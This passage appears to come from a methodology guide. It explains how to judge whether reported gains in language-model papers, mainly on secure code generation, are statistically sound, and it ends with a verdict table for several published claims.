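If the first seeds have produced a promising result, the team can treat them as exploration and test the claim on a new group of fixed size. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), which compares ways of training language models that reuse their layers, lists its exploratory and replication seeds separately. In the hypothetical case, the team would set aside the three models that gave p = 0.09, train perhaps five more with each method, and calculate a new p-value from those alone. This takes more training than adding one seed at a time, but the test is valid whatever the first three models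 showed.

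## What rules should decide whether a reported gain is accepted?

Most readers of a paper cannot retrain its models or rerun its benchmark, but they can judge a reported gain reasonably well from the published numbers if they check what is being claimed and how the comparison was set up before doing any arithmetic. A standard error doesn't help if it was calculated for a different claim or if the baseline ran on different software.

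### Seven questions for a reader with only the paper

1. Which of the three claims do the authors make: one about these tasks, one about tasks of this kind, or one about the training method? Abstracts often make the claim about the method even when the results describe one model.

2. How many tasks, runs and training seeds stand behind it? The count that matters is the one at the level of the claim: tasks for a claim about a model, and trained models, prompt wordings or steering vectors for a claim about a method. When a paper does not state how many programs the model wrote per task, the scores may reveal it. If every score equals a whole number of tasks divided by *N*, each task probably had a single result.

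3. Did the authors run the baseline themselves, in the same setup? If they copied its score from another paper, the difference between the setups may be larger than the gain, and the remaining questions about chance hardly matter.

4. How large is the gain compared with its rough standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the average of the two scores? Near 50%, a gain is two standard errors from zero at about 14 points on 50 tasks, 10 points on 100 tasks and 4 points on 500. The true error is smaller if the authors averaged many programs per task, and larger if the tasks come in groups.

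5. Do the authors release the result for each task? If so, the reader can count the tasks that the change fixed and broke. If not, the reader can assume the most favourable case, in which it broke none. With one result per task, a net gain of five tasks then has a sign-test p-value of 0.06, and every other split gives a higher one. A net gain of five tasks or fewer therefore cannot be significant by this test, whatever the missing data show.

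6. How many variants did the authors try, and on which tasks did they choose the winner? If they chose it on the test tasks, part of the gain is probably luck.

7. Did they score function and security on the same programs? A program that merely returns a constant can look secure, as *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate why the last question matters in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They retrained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with the earlier SafeCoder method. The share of secure programs rose from 75.9% to 87.2% on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that checks only security. But the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2% on the C and C++ tasks of CWEval.

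### When several models agree

Many papers test a change once on each of several models and point out that all of them improved. In a two-sided sign test, five improvements out of five give a p-value of 0.06, and six out of six give 0.03.

The same test applies to losses. Gadey and colleagues report that SEEK raised the secure rate of all five models they tested, by 6.8 to 16.6 points, while largely retaining functional capability. But the functional score fell in all five models, by 0.2 to 6.0 points. If a gain in five out of five models is evidence of safer code, then a drop in five out of five is equally evidence of a functional loss, although the loss is smaller than the gain.

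These p-values are too low when the models share tasks or training data. Suppose half the variance of each measured gain comes from a source all the models share, such as a set of tasks that happens to suit the method. If the errors are normally distributed and the method does nothing, the chance that all *n* gains have the same sign is 2/(*n* + 1). (All *n* gains are positive only when the shared error, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all *n* separate errors, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1). All *n* gains are equally likely to be negative.) Five agreeing models then give p = 0.33, six give p = 0.29, and it would take 39 to reach 0.05. The shared part is probably below half when each task has one sampled answer, because most of the error then comes from separate runs. It is larger when each score averages many answers on a few tasks.

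The second situation applies to SecVecCoder, a method from *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026). It fine-tunes one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then shifts the secure copy's weights away from the vulnerable copy's. The joint score rose for all six models tested, by 2.1 to 36.0 points. All six gains come from the same 803 pairs of training examples and 17 test scenarios, with each scenario worth 5.9 points. The models wrote 100 programs per scenario at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little run-to-run variation. Much of the remaining error comes from the choice of scenarios.

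Wang and colleagues also used those 17 scenarios to choose among three formulas for the shift, each at seven strengths. Twelve other scenarios, about types of weakness absent from the training data, were not used to make this choice. All six models also improved on these twelve, by 2.0 to 39.1 points. This makes it less likely that the choice of scenarios explains the result, but both sets of scenarios tested the same trained models.

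For a reader who wants to use a method on a different model, agreement across models is better evidence than extra seeds on one model. Five seeds on one model show only how the method works there, while testing five models with one seed each varies both the seed and the model, both of which will also differ for the reader. The models should come from different families, because several sizes of one family share much of their training data. Researchers also have to report every model they tried, or the agreement may come from leaving out the failures.

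Running more seeds on one model is better for a reader who will use that same model. It is also needed to explain exceptions such as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which gained only 2.1 points from SecVecCoder. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model needed a stronger shift, but an unlucky training seed could have produced the same result, and their results table doesn't show the spread between seeds.

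### What a dose-response pattern adds

If a change causes a gain, more of the change should usually produce more of the gain, up to a point. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Repairs, One Direction* with a steering vector called CrypSteer. They made matched secure and insecure versions of 12,000 programs that use cryptography. They then looked for one direction in a model's internal activity that separates the two versions across ten kinds of mistake, such as a predictable key or a broken hash function. Adding this vector while the model writes code should make secure choices more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer.

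The table shows the share of secure programs with the vector subtracted, absent and added at the same strength. The last column gives the gain in the share of programs that are both secure and structurally valid.

| Model | Subtracted | No vector | Added | Joint gain from adding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.2% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 9.7 points (7.4 to 12.0) |
| CodeGemma | 28.6% | 46.3% | 56.7% | 5.2 points (3.2 to 7.2) |
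| Qwen | 36.2% | 56.2% | 67.0% | 5.7 points (3.2 to 8.3) |
| Qwen-Coder | 50.4% | 64.2% | 69.5% | 2.3 points (0.6 to 4.1) |
| DeepSeek | 50.8% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 5.0 points (2.4 to 7.7) |

If the vector had no effect, each model's three security scores would be in the predicted order only one time in six, but they are in that order for all five models. Subtracting the vector is an especially useful test because strong interference of any kind might damage a model's programs, but damage alone would not raise security in one direction and lower it in the other.

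Strengthening a change can also do harm. When Lu and colleagues doubled the strength, the joint score fell in four of the five models because more programs were structurally invalid. SecVecCoder also produced less functional code at high strengths. An effect can therefore still be real if the security score keeps rising while the joint score rises and then falls. But picking the strength with the highest joint score also selects for luck. SecVecCoder's joint scores rose by an average of 36% of the baseline score with the best setting for each model, compared with 28% with one setting shared by all models. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the models.

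A dose-response pattern makes run-to-run variation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other errors. All the strengths use the same vector, so the pattern doesn't show whether a vector built from other examples would work. If a change makes a scanner miss vulnerabilities, a stronger version of that change may make it miss more. A pattern over training-set sizes can be stronger evidence because each size needs its own trained model, but four sizes would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The trend in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, described earlier, disappeared when the team added new seeds.

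### Three published claims

**SRCode.** Quan and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token that helps to make a program secure. With this method, SRCode, the joint score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CWEval's C and C++ tasks rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. Nearly all their scores on these tasks match a whole number out of 52, so the model probably solved 20 tasks instead of 15. The rough standard error is 6.6 points, which puts the gain at 1.5 standard errors. Even if the training broke no tasks, the sign test gives p = 0.06. (The paper mentions 64 samples for pass@1. If these scores are averages over that many programs, the standard error is smaller, but there are still only 52 tasks.)

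The same model improved from 61.9% to 74.8% on CyberSecEval, another security benchmark. Both scores are consistent with whole-number counts out of 202, which puts the gain at about 3.9 standard errors. Chance variation in the tasks and answers is very unlikely to explain the gain, but the benchmark counts secure programs whether or not they work. Retraining with SafeCoder also raised the CyberSecEval score, by 9 points, but lowered the joint score.

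All three models that Quan and colleagues trained with SRCode improved on all three security benchmarks. For a claim about the method, this counts as three agreeing results (p = 0.25), one per model, rather than nine separate ones, so the joint gain is provisional.

They also conclude that SRCode does not compromise general ability. On two general programming benchmarks, four of the six scores rose and two stayed the same. If one of these benchmarks, HumanEval Pro, has 164 tasks like the original HumanEval, each of its three comparisons has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and none rules out a 3-point loss. A large average loss is unlikely because none of the six scores fell, but a smaller one remains possible, so this claim is also provisional.

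In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) report that a chain-of-thought prompt reduced the number of programs that compiled. They asked three models to write encryption programs in Rust, using two algorithms and four prompts. With a short, direct prompt, 21 of 60 programs compiled. With the chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to answer questions about security first, only 4 of 60 did. The published p-value for the difference among the four prompts is 0.002.

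The calculation treats all 240 programs as independent, but they are ten repeats, at temperature 0, of each of 24 combinations of model, algorithm and prompt. The repeats added little information. For example, all 20 of the DeepSeek Coder programs that compiled came from two combinations, each of which compiled all ten times.

To compare the direct and chain-of-thought prompts, a reader can treat each pairing of a model with an algorithm as one observation, which gives six observations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder never produced a program that compiled for the ChaCha20-Poly1305 algorithm with any prompt, so at most four pairings can show a difference. Even if the direct prompt did better in all four, the sign test would give p = 0.125.

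The drop is real for some of these exact combinations. Elsayed and colleagues conclude more broadly that chain-of-thought prompting is unsuitable for cryptographic Rust code, but they tested only two programming tasks with one chain-of-thought wording per task, which is too little evidence to confirm or reject that claim. Their explanation is still plausible, because 82% of the chain-of-thought programs that failed called functions that do not exist.

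The evidence for CrypSteer is much better. Lu and colleagues used 200 prompts, five for each combination of four programming languages and ten kinds of mistake. Each model wrote 30 programs per prompt with the vector and 30 without it, using the same 30 sampling seeds and a temperature of 0.8. In testing for significance, they treated each prompt as one observation and corrected for the number of comparisons between methods. The gain in security was significant for all five models, and the joint gain was significant for four.

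Lu and colleagues also rebuilt the vectors without examples of the language under test, without examples of the kind of mistake under test, and without either. Security still improved for every model, by 3.9 to 15.0 points. These tests reused settings chosen with the full data, so they are not completely independent.

When each of the five models counts as one observation, the average security gain is 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 14.4. The gain a company should expect on a sixth model is less certain, with a corresponding range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 21.

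The evidence is weakest on functionality, because nobody ran tests on the programs. "Structurally valid" means that a program compiles or parses, calls suitable functions with compatible arguments and connects the required steps. When Lu and colleagues explored testing with 500 programs, they judged only 76 suitable for a reusable test. One author checked 600 programs by hand without knowing the automatic labels, and agreed with 97% of the security labels. The claim that the vector makes secure choices more common should therefore be accepted for these models and prompts of this kind, but the claim that it produces more secure working programs is provisional.

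A smaller claim in the same paper fails. Lu and colleagues claim that their procedure for selecting the direction adds a benefit over simply averaging the differences between secure and insecure programs, with each difference scaled to the same length. CrypSteer had the higher joint score in four of five models (sign test p = 0.375), but the differences in score ranged from −1.1 to +0.9 points, and every interval includes zero.

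### Adopting a change and claiming to know that it works

Repeated runs can take a long time. Generating programs for the main CrypSteer comparisons took roughly 60 to 195 hours per model. But better evidence often requires using the same amount of computation differently. With the same 240 programs, Elsayed and colleagues could have tested every model and prompt on 20 different cryptographic tasks, generating one program for each task.

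Very large gains need fewer runs, because a gain should be judged relative to its error. But a gain that is large in percentage points may still rest on few tasks. SecVecCoder's 36-point gain, for example, corresponds to about six of 17 scenarios. Unusually large gains are also a reason to check the baseline.

Significance thresholds are arbitrary, and a p-value of 0.06 is nearly as strong evidence as one of 0.04. The joint gain for Qwen-Coder with CrypSteer has an interval from 0.6 to 4.1 points, which excludes zero, but the gain is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is probably positive and probably small, and it would be a mistake to call it real or unreal based on a threshold alone. A threshold is still useful if a team sets it before the evaluation, because it keeps the team from lowering its standards after seeing the result.

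A team may also sensibly adopt a change on weak evidence. Suppose the change brings a benefit *G* if it works and costs *L* if it does not. Adopting it is worthwhile when the probability *q* that it works satisfies

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If the change is a line in a prompt that the team can easily delete, *L* might be a quarter of *G*, and a 20% chance of success is enough to justify adopting it. But adopting the change doesn't justify claiming that it works. If the team adopts ten such changes, each with a 73% chance of helping, and reports them all as improvements, it will be wrong about three of them on average.

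Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, borrows a similar distinction from GRADE, a system that rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A strong recommendation to try something that takes few resources can therefore rest on poor evidence, as long as the authors state both ratings.

A claim that code is safe needs stronger evidence because people may check the code less if they believe it. Suppose a company wants to reduce its code reviews because a new model writes safer code, and a wrong decision would cost ten times what a right one saves. By the same formula, the company needs to be more than 91% sure. It could adopt the model and keep the reviews with far less certainty. False confidence is a realistic danger, since Wang and colleagues cite studies in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure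 code while becoming more confident in it.

Mistakes about safety are also harder to notice and undo. A user soon finds out that a program does not work, but a vulnerability can stay hidden until someone exploits it, and deleting the prompt will not reverse the attack. An ordinary scan may miss the vulnerability too. When Elsayed and colleagues ran CodeQL on the 56 programs that compiled, it gave two warnings, both false. Their own analyser found a fixed key written into one program and, in another, the reuse of a value that must be new for each encryption. An attacker needs only one such flaw, so a better average rate does not prove that any particular program is safe.

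### A table of verdicts

The conditions below are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. "No evidence either way" means the change may still help or harm.

| Verdict | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The authors ran the baseline in the same setup. The gain is at least two standard errors from zero, counting every source of error that the claim involves. For a claim about a method, that means about five or more seeds, or six or more varied models, unless the gain is far larger than any plausible spread. The authors chose variants on other tasks or corrected for the choice. For security, they scored function on the same programs and checked the security labels by hand. | CrypSteer makes secure choices more common in the five models tested |
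| Provisional | The baseline comes from the same setup and the gain is at least one standard error from zero, but another condition for acceptance is missing. A claim of no functional loss is provisional when the scores show no fall but do not exclude a loss beyond the margin. | SecVecCoder's joint gains; SRCode's joint gain and its claim of no functional loss |
| No evidence either way | The gain is below one standard error, the baseline comes from a different setup that could explain the gain, or the study has almost no independent observations at the level of the claim. A security score without functional results also belongs here if the claim is about usable code. | Chain-of-thought prompts harm cryptographic code in general; CrypSteer's selection procedure beats simple averaging |
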